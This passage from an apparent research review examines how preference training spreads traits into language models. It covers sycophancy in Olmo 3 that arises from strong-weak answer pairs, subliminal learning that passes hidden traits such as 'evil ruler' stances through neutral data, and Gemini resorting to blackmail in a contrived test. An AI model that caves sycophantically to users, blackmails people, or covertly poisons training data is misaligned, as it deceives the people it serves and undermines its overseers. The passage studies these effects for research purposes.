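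OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, so testing the changes separately could have missed a harmful one. In that account, OpenAI didn't report how it weighted the rewards, how strongly it optimized the model, or whether the new reward exaggerated what users preferred. It also didn't describe any retraining with one change removed. Retraining without the thumbs ratings would show how much they contributed to the sycophancy, and retraining with the same ratings at a lower weight would show how much depended on how OpenAI combined the rewards. New human judgments of the update's highest-scoring answers could show whether users really preferred them.

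## Can a trait pass through preference data that never shows it?

Preference optimization can make a model more sycophantic even when the training pairs contain almost no sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues asked 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, then objected to each correct answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 gave up 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO. Reinforcement learning afterwards barely changed the rate.

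Yang and colleagues found a much smaller rise at the same stage, but their more persistent simulated users already made the model give in often before DPO. Blank and colleagues found a similar ceiling when the objection named a particular wrong option, with the model giving in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. The increase therefore appears only with objections the model had mostly resisted before DPO.

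### When a strong model writes every winning answer

In the Olmo 3 preference pairs that had no judge, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, wrote the rejected one. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, call the theory behind such pairs the delta learning hypothesis. When faced with objections, Qwen3-32B gave up 13.6% of its correct answers, while Qwen3-0.6B gave up only 0.6%.

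To see which pairs were responsible, Blank and colleagues trained new copies of the SFT model, called students, on different parts of the data.

| Training after SFT | Gives in to a plain objection | Gives in when the objection names a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| DPO on all pairs | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| DPO on strong-weak pairs only | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| DPO on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 only | 21.1% | 97.0% |
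| DPO on strong-weak pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| SFT on all the preferred answers | 21.3% | 98.2% |

The strong-weak pairs had the largest effect, and reversing their labels nearly stopped the student from giving in to plain objections. (The paper's main text gives 35% instead of 38.1% for the original labels.) But the reversed labels also taught the student to write like a much weaker model. It scored 39.3% on the full multiple-choice test, compared with 57.7% for the student trained on the original labels, partly because it often rambled past the length limit without choosing an option. A low rate of giving in does not necessarily show good judgment, since a model might also repeat its answer because it handles conversation badly.

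The same thing happened with Tülu 3, which has a different base model. Its developers had used a GPT judge to choose among answers from many models, and DPO lowered the rate of giving in from 11.4% to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but changed both the answers and how winners were picked, always preferring Qwen3-32B's answer to Qwen3-0.6B's. DPO on these pairs raised the rate from 11.4% to 27.0%.

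### Predicting the student from its teachers

Blank and colleagues then trained 15 students on answers from nine models in the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, always pairing two models from the same family. As a predictor they used

ln(s_C / s_R)

where s_C is how often the model that wrote the winning answers gives up a correct answer, and s_R is the same rate for the model that wrote the losing ones. This log-ratio accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76).

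The formula comes from DPO itself. If one model writes every winner and another writes every loser, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of p_C(y)/p_R(y), where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y. Putting that reward into the exact solution gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × (p_C(y) / p_R(y))^(1/β) / Z

An answer can therefore become common in the student even when it is rare in both teachers. Suppose the student and the strong teacher each give in 10% of the time, and the weak teacher 1% of the time. Imitating the strong teacher would leave the student at 10%. With β = 1, the formula raises it to 55%, because giving in is ten times as common in the strong teacher as in the weak one. The same pattern appears in Olmo 3, where the student trained on the strong-weak pairs gave in almost three times as often as Qwen3-32B.

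However, the formula doesn't fully explain the result. It describes answers to the kinds of prompts used in training, and almost none of those prompts showed a user objecting to a correct answer. The student must have generalized from ordinary answers to behaviour under pressure, and the formula doesn't explain why.

The correlation also depends heavily on Qwen3-0.6B, whose very low rate produces extreme ratios. Among the ten pairings without it, the R² calculated from the paper's figures is only about 0.2. Some of those pairings contradict the predictor. Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, so using its answers as the winners should have made the student give in less often, but the student's rate doubled to 24.5%. When the two models swapped roles, the rate fell to 6.6%.

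In the OLMo 2 family, the smaller model gives in more often than the larger one. Using the smaller model's answers as the winners raised the student's sycophancy rate to 17.9%, while using the larger model's answers left it at about 12%. This suggests that students don't simply become more sycophantic when a larger model writes the winning answers. They may have learned something that often accompanies sycophancy, such as a general readiness to revise an answer, rather than sycophancy itself.

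### Looking for sycophancy in the pairs

A person reading Olmo 3's preference data would find little to object to. Only 4% of the examples are multi-turn conversations. Blank and colleagues searched these for users correcting the model and found 11 factual corrections. In all 11, both answers did what the user asked, and the preferred one was simply better.

A subtler possibility is that the labels reward agreement in general, as the covariance account of sycophancy would require. Claude Sonnet 5 rated how far each answer endorsed the user's view, without knowing which answer had won. It found agreement in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed the user's belief, that answer won 87.3% of the time if the belief was true but 10.6% if it was false, so in these comparisons the labels favoured truth over agreement.

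The researchers checked whether a small set of bad examples had escaped notice. They recorded how DPO had changed the model's internal activity on the test questions, then ranked the preference pairs by how closely the difference between the winning and losing answers matched that change. Removing as many as 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs had little effect on sycophancy, although removing 30,000 in earlier work had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour.

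Training on random samples of the strong-weak pairs suggests why. The student gave in 14.3% of the time after 10,000 pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 31.1% after 75,000. About 75,000 random pairs are enough to match the official DPO model, so a developer could delete most of the dataset and still get a sycophantic model. The researchers conclude that a faint signal is spread across the whole dataset, although a better filter might still find pairs that matter more.

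### Imitation or contrast

SFT on the preferred answers, which never uses the rejected ones, raised the sycophancy rate by 8.8 points, less than half the 19.1-point rise from DPO. The researchers also tried six other objectives that learn from both preferred and rejected answers, to check whether DPO was unusual. All six produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, with rates from 32% to 45%.

Those figures are not equally reliable. With the APO-Down objective, about half of the student's replies to objections contained no readable choice, but ORPO had almost no unreadable replies and still reached 44%. The methods also used different learning rates and penalties, so their exact ranking means little. The experiment does show that imitating the strong teacher can't account for the whole effect and that much of it depends on learning the contrast with the weak one.

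### How many weak signals add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a general explanation for effects of this kind. They begin with system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. A system prompt such as "You really love owls" slightly changes the probability of every possible answer, including answers that have nothing to do with owls. Their theory is that these changes have a simple structure:

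log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩

Here, s is the system prompt, p the user's prompt and r the response. The functions φ and ψ turn text into lists of roughly 10,000 numbers, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. Subtracting the value without a system prompt leaves a direction that represents loving owls. Almost every response points slightly towards or away from that direction.

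Training adds up these small leans. Suppose there are 25,000 preference pairs, none of which appears to concern owls. Each pushes the model 0.02 units towards owls and 1 unit along some other direction, forwards or backwards at random. The pushes towards owls add up to 500 units, while the random ones mostly cancel and typically leave about 158, so the combined effect is mainly a push towards owls.

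To test the theory, Aden-Ali and colleagues measured how much a system prompt increased a model's preference for the winning answer over the losing one in each pair. In a method they call logit-linear selection, they kept the highest-scoring pairs and trained another model on them without the system prompt. Shetty (2026) explains in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* that the experiments kept the top tenth of a public preference dataset and removed examples directly related to the target behaviour. One model was trained on pairs selected for a love of elephants, with every mention of elephants removed. When asked about budgeting, it warned of "the elephant in the bushes". Models trained on English-only pairs answered in other languages, and models trained on pairs selected with an "evil ruler" prompt endorsed crushing dissent. The selected pairs also passed on traits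 to models from other families.

The theory also accounts for an earlier discovery. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers often came to prefer the same animal, an effect they called subliminal learning. Syla and Li (2026) explain in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, their notes on a lecture by Shetty, that sequences written under the owl prompt are generally a little more probable with that prompt than without it. Training on each sequence therefore shifts the second model slightly towards preferring owls, and these shifts add up over thousands of sequences.

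Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found that Llama models hardly picked up the teacher's favourite animal under the usual training recipe, but did when the researchers trained only the part of the model that represents individual tokens. The numbers contained the information in both cases, so whether the student acquired the trait depended on the training method.

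Nobody has shown that this mechanism made Olmo 3 sycophantic. Blank and colleagues tried logit-linear selection on the strong-weak pairs, using a system prompt about yielding to social pressure. With Olmo 3's own training settings, a student trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. With the more aggressive settings that Aden-Ali and colleagues had used, the difference was under 3 points. The method worked on an older dataset without strong-weak pairs. Blank and colleagues think the signal is already spread throughout Olmo 3's pairs, so selection adds little. Alternatively, the system prompt may not have captured what the student was learning.

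### Can raters' traits pass through neutral text?

In all these experiments, the trait came from the models that wrote the answers or from a deliberate selection of pairs. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) asked whether a rater's choices alone could pass on a trait. A neutral model wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and a second copy of the same model acted as the judge. The researchers measured how much a system prompt about loving cats raised the probability the judge assigned to each sequence. They labelled the sequence with the largest increase the winner and the one with the smallest the loser.

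DPO on these pairs made the neutral model more likely to choose a cat as its favourite animal, and reversing the labels made it less likely. The gap between the two versions was 13.3 on the study's scale for cats, 13.2 for lions and 1.4 for pandas. The gap between SFT on the winning sequences and SFT on the losing ones was 1.2 for cats, 2.3 for lions and 1.4 for pandas. Training on the contrast between sequences therefore had a much larger effect than imitation for cats and lions, but not for pandas.

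But real AI raters don't usually choose this way. When the judge read two sequences and said which it preferred, the results were weak and inconsistent. With one such judge, the model trained on the reversed labels liked cats more on every question, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A biased judge can pass on a trait through meaningless text, but so far clear results have required access to the judge's internal probabilities.

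Human raters' backgrounds might leave similar traces in ordinary conversations. In a small experiment posted to an online forum, two researchers at Stanford trained four copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on neutral conversations from PRISM, the dataset of ratings from 75 countries. Each copy learned from about 600 preference pairs rated by people in one country: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. The researchers then compared the models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in each country.

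No model showed a reliable sign of having picked up its raters' opinions. All four models matched American and British opinion best, with similarity scores of about 0.74, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for Chile and Mexico. The American and British models matched their own countries slightly better than the average of the other three, and the Chilean and Mexican models slightly worse. This pattern would appear even if training had done nothing, because every model started closer to American and British opinion.

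The differences in style were small as well. The American model used more colons and the British one more question marks. Only 3 of 22 measures of style differed reliably, and chance alone would produce about one. A classifier used to tell the two models' texts apart was right 52.7% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

This experiment was too small to rule out an effect. In Olmo 3's case, even 10,000 strong-weak pairs raised sycophancy by less than 2 points, so 600 pairs from a varied group of people might have no detectable effect. The researchers accepted pairs whose scores differed by as little as 2 points, a small gap given how inconsistent some PRISM ratings are. They also didn't train two models on raters from the same country, which would have shown how much models differ by chance.

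### Transmission or distortion?

The label reversal is the evidence for calling Olmo 3's sycophancy content transmission. The two runs used the same text and algorithm, but swapping winners and losers changed the sycophancy rate from three times the starting level to almost zero. The Tülu 3 experiment also shows that a different set of preferred answers can reverse the direction of the change. If the procedure produced the effect regardless of the data, changing the preferred answers would not reverse it.

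There are also good reasons to call it procedural distortion. No rater asked for a model that gives in. Hiring different raters would have changed little, because someone who read the pairs and picked the better answers would mostly have chosen Qwen3-32B's. The trait came from the models that wrote the answers, and the objective turned a difference between those models into a much larger tendency in the student. Blank and colleagues lean towards this view and describe sycophancy here as a feature of preference learning itself.

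The direction of the effect is content transmission, because it follows which model's answers the developers labelled as winners. The content transmitted is the behaviour of the models that wrote the answers, not anyone's opinion about sycophancy. Much of the effect's size is procedural distortion, since SFT on the preferred answers produced less than half of the rise. This division is approximate because SFT ignores the rejected answers, which are also part of the preferences in the data.

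Preference data can contain a signal that isn't visible in any one example, so the fact that nobody noticed a trait in the data is weaker evidence of distortion than it seems. Hu and colleagues developed a method for finding such signals. It searches for an internal input that makes a model fit the training data better, has the model describe that input in words, and keeps the description that fits best. On pairs selected with a prompt about an evil AI, one result described a malevolent AI whose "sole purpose is to deliver maximum suffering to others". For almost every model tested, at least one of three attempts produced a description from which another model could often identify the hidden trait. Random pairs almost always produced generic descriptions.

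Hu and colleagues have not yet applied the method to Olmo 3's pairs. If it produced a description of a model that yields to pressure, developers could detect the problem before training. In the meantime, Blank and colleagues suggest generating the answers with models that are about equally sycophantic, or using a judge to pick from a large pool of models, as Tülu 3's developers did.

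## With the data or the algorithm held fixed, which one changes the model?

Changing either the data or the algorithm can change the model, but the size of the effect depends on the one held fixed. In experiments on political stances, ordinary preference data changed models only modestly, while data built from opposing views changed them drastically under DPO and hardly at all under another algorithm. Similarly, DPO removes much of the variety in one model's answers but little in another's. When the effects of data and algorithm depend on each other, there is no single answer to the common question of what share of a change comes from each.

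### When a model acquires its stances

Bhatia and colleagues used 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty, to track models' answers during training. At regular intervals, the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

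SFT had a large effect, shifting the model toward the stance most common in the example answers. One of the two datasets, WildChat, contains real conversations with GPT-3.5. On the tested topics, 72% of its examples were neutral, and most of the neutral ones in a sample were refusals. The other dataset, Alpaca, contains answers that an older OpenAI model wrote to machine-generated instructions, and 67% of those were supportive. A small Llama 3 model became much more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat. When trained on Alpaca instead, it became 15 points more supportive and hardly more neutral.

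The researchers then applied three preference-optimization algorithms, PPO, DPO and SimPO, to standard datasets. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score each preferred answer above the rejected one by a set margin. The table shows how many percentage points each algorithm added to the model's support after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by AI.

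| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate action | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of standard preference data as "minimal to no value drift", which understates some of these shifts. A shift of 27 points isn't far short of the 38 points by which WildChat had raised neutrality on immigration. The direction of the shift also varied by algorithm. All three made the model less neutral, but SimPO turned the lost neutrality into support for climate action, while DPO raised opposition by 10 points and support by only 1. With 50 questions per topic, some of this difference may be due to chance.

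The researchers say the changes are small because standard datasets contain little disagreement about values. They compared the stances of the winning and losing answers in UltraFeedback and in an Anthropic dataset, and in most pairs the stances were nearly the same. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style. If both answers support immigration, no algorithm can learn much about the rater's view of immigration from the choice between them.

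### The same answers under three algorithms

To test this explanation, the researchers used their 9,453 synthetic pairs, each with one supporting and one opposing answer to a prompt from the same two datasets. The next table shows how far a Llama 3 model trained on WildChat moved towards the side labelled the winner, in percentage points.

| Topic | Winning side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
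| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| | Opposition | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| | Opposition | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Climate action | Support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| | Opposition | +4 | +57 | +2 |

Under DPO, the labels almost entirely determined how the model's stance on abortion changed. It moved 84 points towards support or 90 points towards opposition, depending only on which answers the researchers had marked as winners. This is one of the clearest cases in the literature of a model taking on the content of its preference labels. It also shows that preference optimization can change stances, so the small changes on standard data must have another cause.

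Bhatia and colleagues read the DPO results differently, arguing that DPO amplifies a stance the model already leans towards and shifts the model only partway in the other direction. The immigration figures fit that description weakly. The other two topics don't fit it at all, since on those the model moved further towards opposition than towards support. SimPO was the lopsided algorithm, moving the model towards support on all three topics and almost never towards opposition, even though it has no penalty tying the model to its starting point.

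The differences between algorithms are harder to interpret, because the researchers used the settings earlier work recommends for each one. DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 20 times as high as that of PPO and SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty and SimPO's modest shifts to its margin. But DPO's objective comes from the same KL penalty, and β, which sets the penalty's strength, was 0.1 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO, so PPO's penalty was nominally weaker. PPO also learns through a separate reward model, and reward models can end up with different values even after training on identical data. The experiment therefore compares three common combinations of algorithm and settings, and can't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

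PPO sometimes changes stances too. When training started from a model fine-tuned on Alpaca and the preference data favored answers opposing immigration, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 37 points, compared with 26 for DPO. The paper reports identical stance changes for a Llama model and a Qwen model in this condition, so one set is probably a copying mistake, but PPO moved the model further than DPO did whichever model the figures belong to.

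Bhatia and colleagues also appear to describe DPO's β backwards. They write that a smaller β keeps the model closer to its starting point, but the exact solution divides the raters' log-odds by β, so a smaller β moves the model further away. Their own equations imply this too, and they describe β correctly for PPO. They nevertheless report that varying β in their DPO runs confirmed their description of DPO. One possible reason is that β also multiplies the size of DPO's training steps, so a larger β might move the model further in a run that stops well short of the solution.

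### Gemini without the later stages

Another way to find the source of a change is to leave out part of the training. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 Google DeepMind post by Josh Engels and colleagues, compares the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only SFT after pretraining. The SFT-only and released models scored about the same in tests covering ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, answers to harmful ones, cheating on a programming task, and 50,000 anonymized user prompts.

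This result, from far larger models, agrees with what Bhatia and colleagues found for standard preference data. The Google DeepMind researchers warn against applying it to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. Readers of their post suggested another explanation: the company's later safety training may simply be weak. Another reader asked how the pretrained models score before any SFT. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the effect comes from pretraining and how much from SFT.

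*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), a follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team, shows why the training stage where a trait appears isn't necessarily its source. It examines three traits that Gemini has after SFT: doubting that the year is really 2026, resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario, and expressing distress when a user repeatedly says it is wrong. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro in one run and from other companies' models in the others.

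The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers and largely disappeared when other models had. Both traits therefore came mostly from the model that wrote the answers. Distress, however, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which model had answered them.

The researchers could also remove date confusion by replacing Gemini's answers to the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Deleting those prompts instead had almost no effect, because the model picked up the same behaviour from the remaining answers. Olmo 3 likewise remained sycophantic after tens of thousands of suspicious pairs were deleted.

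SFT can therefore pass on habits that another model learned from its raters, as with sycophancy. WildChat's refusals are probably an example, since they came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already tuned with human feedback.

### How Olmo 3 lost its variety

Training changes the range of a model's answers as well as its stances. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, from summaries and mathematics to stories and questions about values. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, and a separate model converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Diversity was measured as the average distance between these lists, which is 0 when all 16 answers mean the same thing.

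Olmo 3 has two main lines, Think and Instruct, and both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while Instruct models answer directly. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's variety was left after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| After | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38% | 62% |
| DPO | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

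The Think line lost 62% of its original variety during SFT and another 4 percentage points during DPO, while the Instruct line lost 38% during SFT and another 23 points during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the SFT data. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated the examples for Think, while those for Instruct came from a wider mix of sources. When SFT has already narrowed a model's answers, DPO has little variety left to remove.

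However, the two lines aren't independent, because the developers began Instruct's SFT from the Think model that had already finished its own SFT. Variety in the Instruct line therefore fell to 38% of its original level during Think's SFT, then rose to 62% during Instruct's own SFT. Instruct's 38% loss at SFT is the net result of both stages. The comparison can't show how narrow the model would have become if Instruct's SFT had started from the pretrained model.

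The DPO data differed too. Think learned from about 200,000 pairs in which a strong model had written the preferred response and a weak model the rejected one. Instruct learned from about 260,000 pairs, including longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Instruct's greater loss of variety could come from those pairs, from how much variety it had left to lose, or from both. Training each model on the other's pairs would help separate these explanations, but the researchers only had the versions that Olmo's developers had released.

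The averages also combine two very different patterns. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the Instruct line lost 8% of the original variety by the end of SFT and another 48 percentage points during DPO. On questions about values from PRISM, it lost 65% by the end of SFT and only another 11 points during DPO. Stories followed the PRISM pattern. On contested questions, where a loss of variety is most worrying, most of the variety was gone before either line reached preference optimization.

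Six more versions of Olmo 3 were trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without SFT or DPO. They kept an average of 93% of the original variety. Reinforcement learning can therefore leave variety almost intact, but these models had also improved much less. They answered between 50% and 61% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 93% for the finished Think model, and their stories were no better than the pretrained model's. They were also rewarded mainly for tasks such as mathematics, code and following instructions, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning on a learned model of human preferences.

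When the researchers made Think models answer without reasoning first, the lost variety generally did not return, and accuracy fell sharply on several tasks. In the finished models' stories, variety of wording had risen from 0.23 to 0.80 on the study's scale, while variety of meaning had fallen from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Removing errors or narrowing the correct answers

Some of this loss of variety is welcome. If a pretrained model gives 16 different answers to a sum and a finished model gives the right one 16 times, variety has fallen because the errors are gone. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a real narrowing by measuring variety both over all the answers and over the correct ones only.

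On the grade-school mathematics problems, the variety of all answers fell by 0.094, from 0.172 in the pretrained model to 0.078 in the finished Instruct model. Among correct answers, it fell by 0.061, from 0.135 to 0.074. About 65% of the loss therefore remains when wrong answers are excluded, and the rest comes from removing errors. The table repeats this calculation for other tasks, using the study's figures.

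| Task | Drop among all answers | Drop among correct answers | Share that persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.195 | 0.178 | 91% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.094 | 0.061 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.222 | 0.138 | 62% |
| Programming puzzles (HumanEval) | 0.318 | 0.032 | 10% |

The paper's text gives broadly similar shares except for MBPP, where it attributes 38% to real narrowing. In this calculation, 38% is the share left for error removal, so the two shares may be swapped in the text.

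The HumanEval figure also needs caution, because it may understate the narrowing. The researchers could measure variety among correct answers only on problems that a model had solved at least twice in 16 attempts. The pretrained model rarely did so, which means its figure covers only the few problems that were easy for it, while the finished model's figure covers nearly all the problems. Easy problems may have only one natural solution, which would make the pretrained model's correct answers look less varied than they would be on harder problems.

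Nobody can do this calculation for student debt, because there is no list of correct answers to sort by. Some of a pretrained model's variety on such a question is also worthless, since the model may drift into reader comments or an unrelated article. On PRISM questions, judges preferred the finished models' answers more than 90% of the time. It is not known how much of the lost variety was genuine points of view, and Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell from their measures which perspectives disappeared.

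### Raters who like familiar text

Earlier research mostly attributed the loss of variety in models' answers to the reward stage. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared models after each stage and found that RLHF made answers less varied than SFT did, although it also helped models cope with unfamiliar inputs. Variety fell both among repeated answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) complicated that explanation by measuring variety in both next-token predictions and complete answers, and finding that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently.

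Later studies still disagree about which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After DPO, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions produced answers that all meant the same thing. On the same benchmark, Olmo 3's Instruct line also lost most of its variety during DPO, but the Think line lost it during SFT. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that the stage depends on the model family. It adds that a loss of variety isn't guaranteed, because some models give answers that are more varied than the human data they are supposed to match.

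Researchers can sometimes find the source of a model's habit directly. One open model kept writing about lighthouses and someone called Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced this to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data. The model had learned a narrow habit from narrow examples, so no further explanation is needed.

Raters may contribute to the problem less visibly. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people tend to prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They draw on cognitive psychology and look for the bias in preference datasets. According to the summary of the evidence in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, raters favour answers to which a pretrained model assigns higher probability, even when the two answers are equally correct. A reward model that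 predicted these raters perfectly would learn the same preference.

To see what this does, suppose that an answer's reward is its quality, q(y), plus a bonus for familiarity, α × log π_ref(y). Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β) / Z

The bonus raises the starting model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, so answers that were already common become more common. If the starting model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, training with no typicality bias would leave those rates unchanged. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the power is 2 and the more common answer rises to 69%. At β = 0.02, the power is 6 and it rises to 92%.

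This effect comes partly from the raters' preferences. If raters disliked familiar text as much as they now like it, the power at β = 0.1 would be zero, and the model would give the two answers equally often. But a mild preference becomes a strong one only when β is small. Zhang, Yu and colleagues present typicality bias as an alternative to explanations that blame the algorithm, yet the formula always divides the raters' bias by β.

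Typicality bias can't directly explain everything that happened to Olmo 3. No rater chose between the answers in Think's strong-weak pairs, and most of the Think line's loss came before DPO. Human taste could still have influenced Olmo 3 indirectly, through the models that wrote the SFT examples.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training, in which the user asks the model for several answers along with their probabilities. They report that this avoids the loss of variety. Their result seems to conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem, but Karouzos and colleagues tested only turning off the model's reasoning, a much narrower change. A model may still be able to produce unusual answers that it almost never gives when asked for just one.

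### Why the blame can't be divided

The results of Bhatia and colleagues show the problem with summarizing the influence of data and algorithm as a percentage split, such as 60% data and 40% algorithm. This table gives the change in support for immigration, in percentage points, for two datasets and three algorithms. The runs appear to have used the same starting model, although the paper doesn't state this for UltraFeedback.

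| Data | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Synthetic pairs, supporting answers win | 0 | +53 | +15 |

Switching from PPO on UltraFeedback to DPO on the synthetic pairs increases the shift in support by 42 points, from 11 to 53. Changing the data first reduces the shift by 11 points, and then changing the algorithm increases it by 53. Changing the algorithm first reduces the shift by 9 points, and then changing the data increases it by 51. The data's contribution therefore depends on the order of the changes. Averaging the two orders assigns 20 points to the data and 22 to the algorithm, but no step in either order has an effect of that size.

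The geneticist Richard Lewontin examined the same problem in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), written during a dispute over how much of the variation in IQ is genetic. He observed that if two people lay bricks, we can measure their contributions to the wall by counting each person's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. The contributions of genes and environments can't be separated this way either, because the effect of a gene often depends on the environment.

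Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, divides the variation in a table of results into a share for each factor and a share for their interaction, the part that neither factor explains by itself. Lewontin objected that these shares describe only the mix of genes and environments in the sample. With a different mix, the shares change even though every gene works as before.

The same happens with training methods. Applying the analysis to two algorithms at a time from the table above gives these shares.

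| Algorithms compared | Data | Algorithm | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and DPO | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| DPO and SimPO | 40% | 8% | 51% |
| PPO and SimPO | 26% | 65% | 9% |

The algorithm explains either 8% or 65% of the variation, depending on which two algorithms the researcher tested, even though no measurement changes between the rows. Claims that one stage or ingredient dominates also depend on which options were compared. For example, a study that compares two similar datasets and two very different algorithms will tend to find that the algorithm matters most.

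Dividing an effect among its causes makes sense when the causes add together, as the starting model's lean and the rewards do in log-odds. The raters' preference and β don't add, because the formula divides the preference by β. A β of 0.1 accounts for nine-tenths of a majority's gain when measured from β = 1 but only half when measured from β = 0.2, and neither baseline is more correct.

Lewontin recommended studying the norm of reaction, which records how each genotype turns out in each environment. For language models, the equivalent is a table of results for each combination of starting model, data and algorithm. Developers can use it to answer practical questions that they couldn't answer with a percentage. According to the figures above, a developer who replaces UltraFeedback with the synthetic pairs should expect support for immigration to fall by 11 points with PPO but rise by 51 points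 with DPO.
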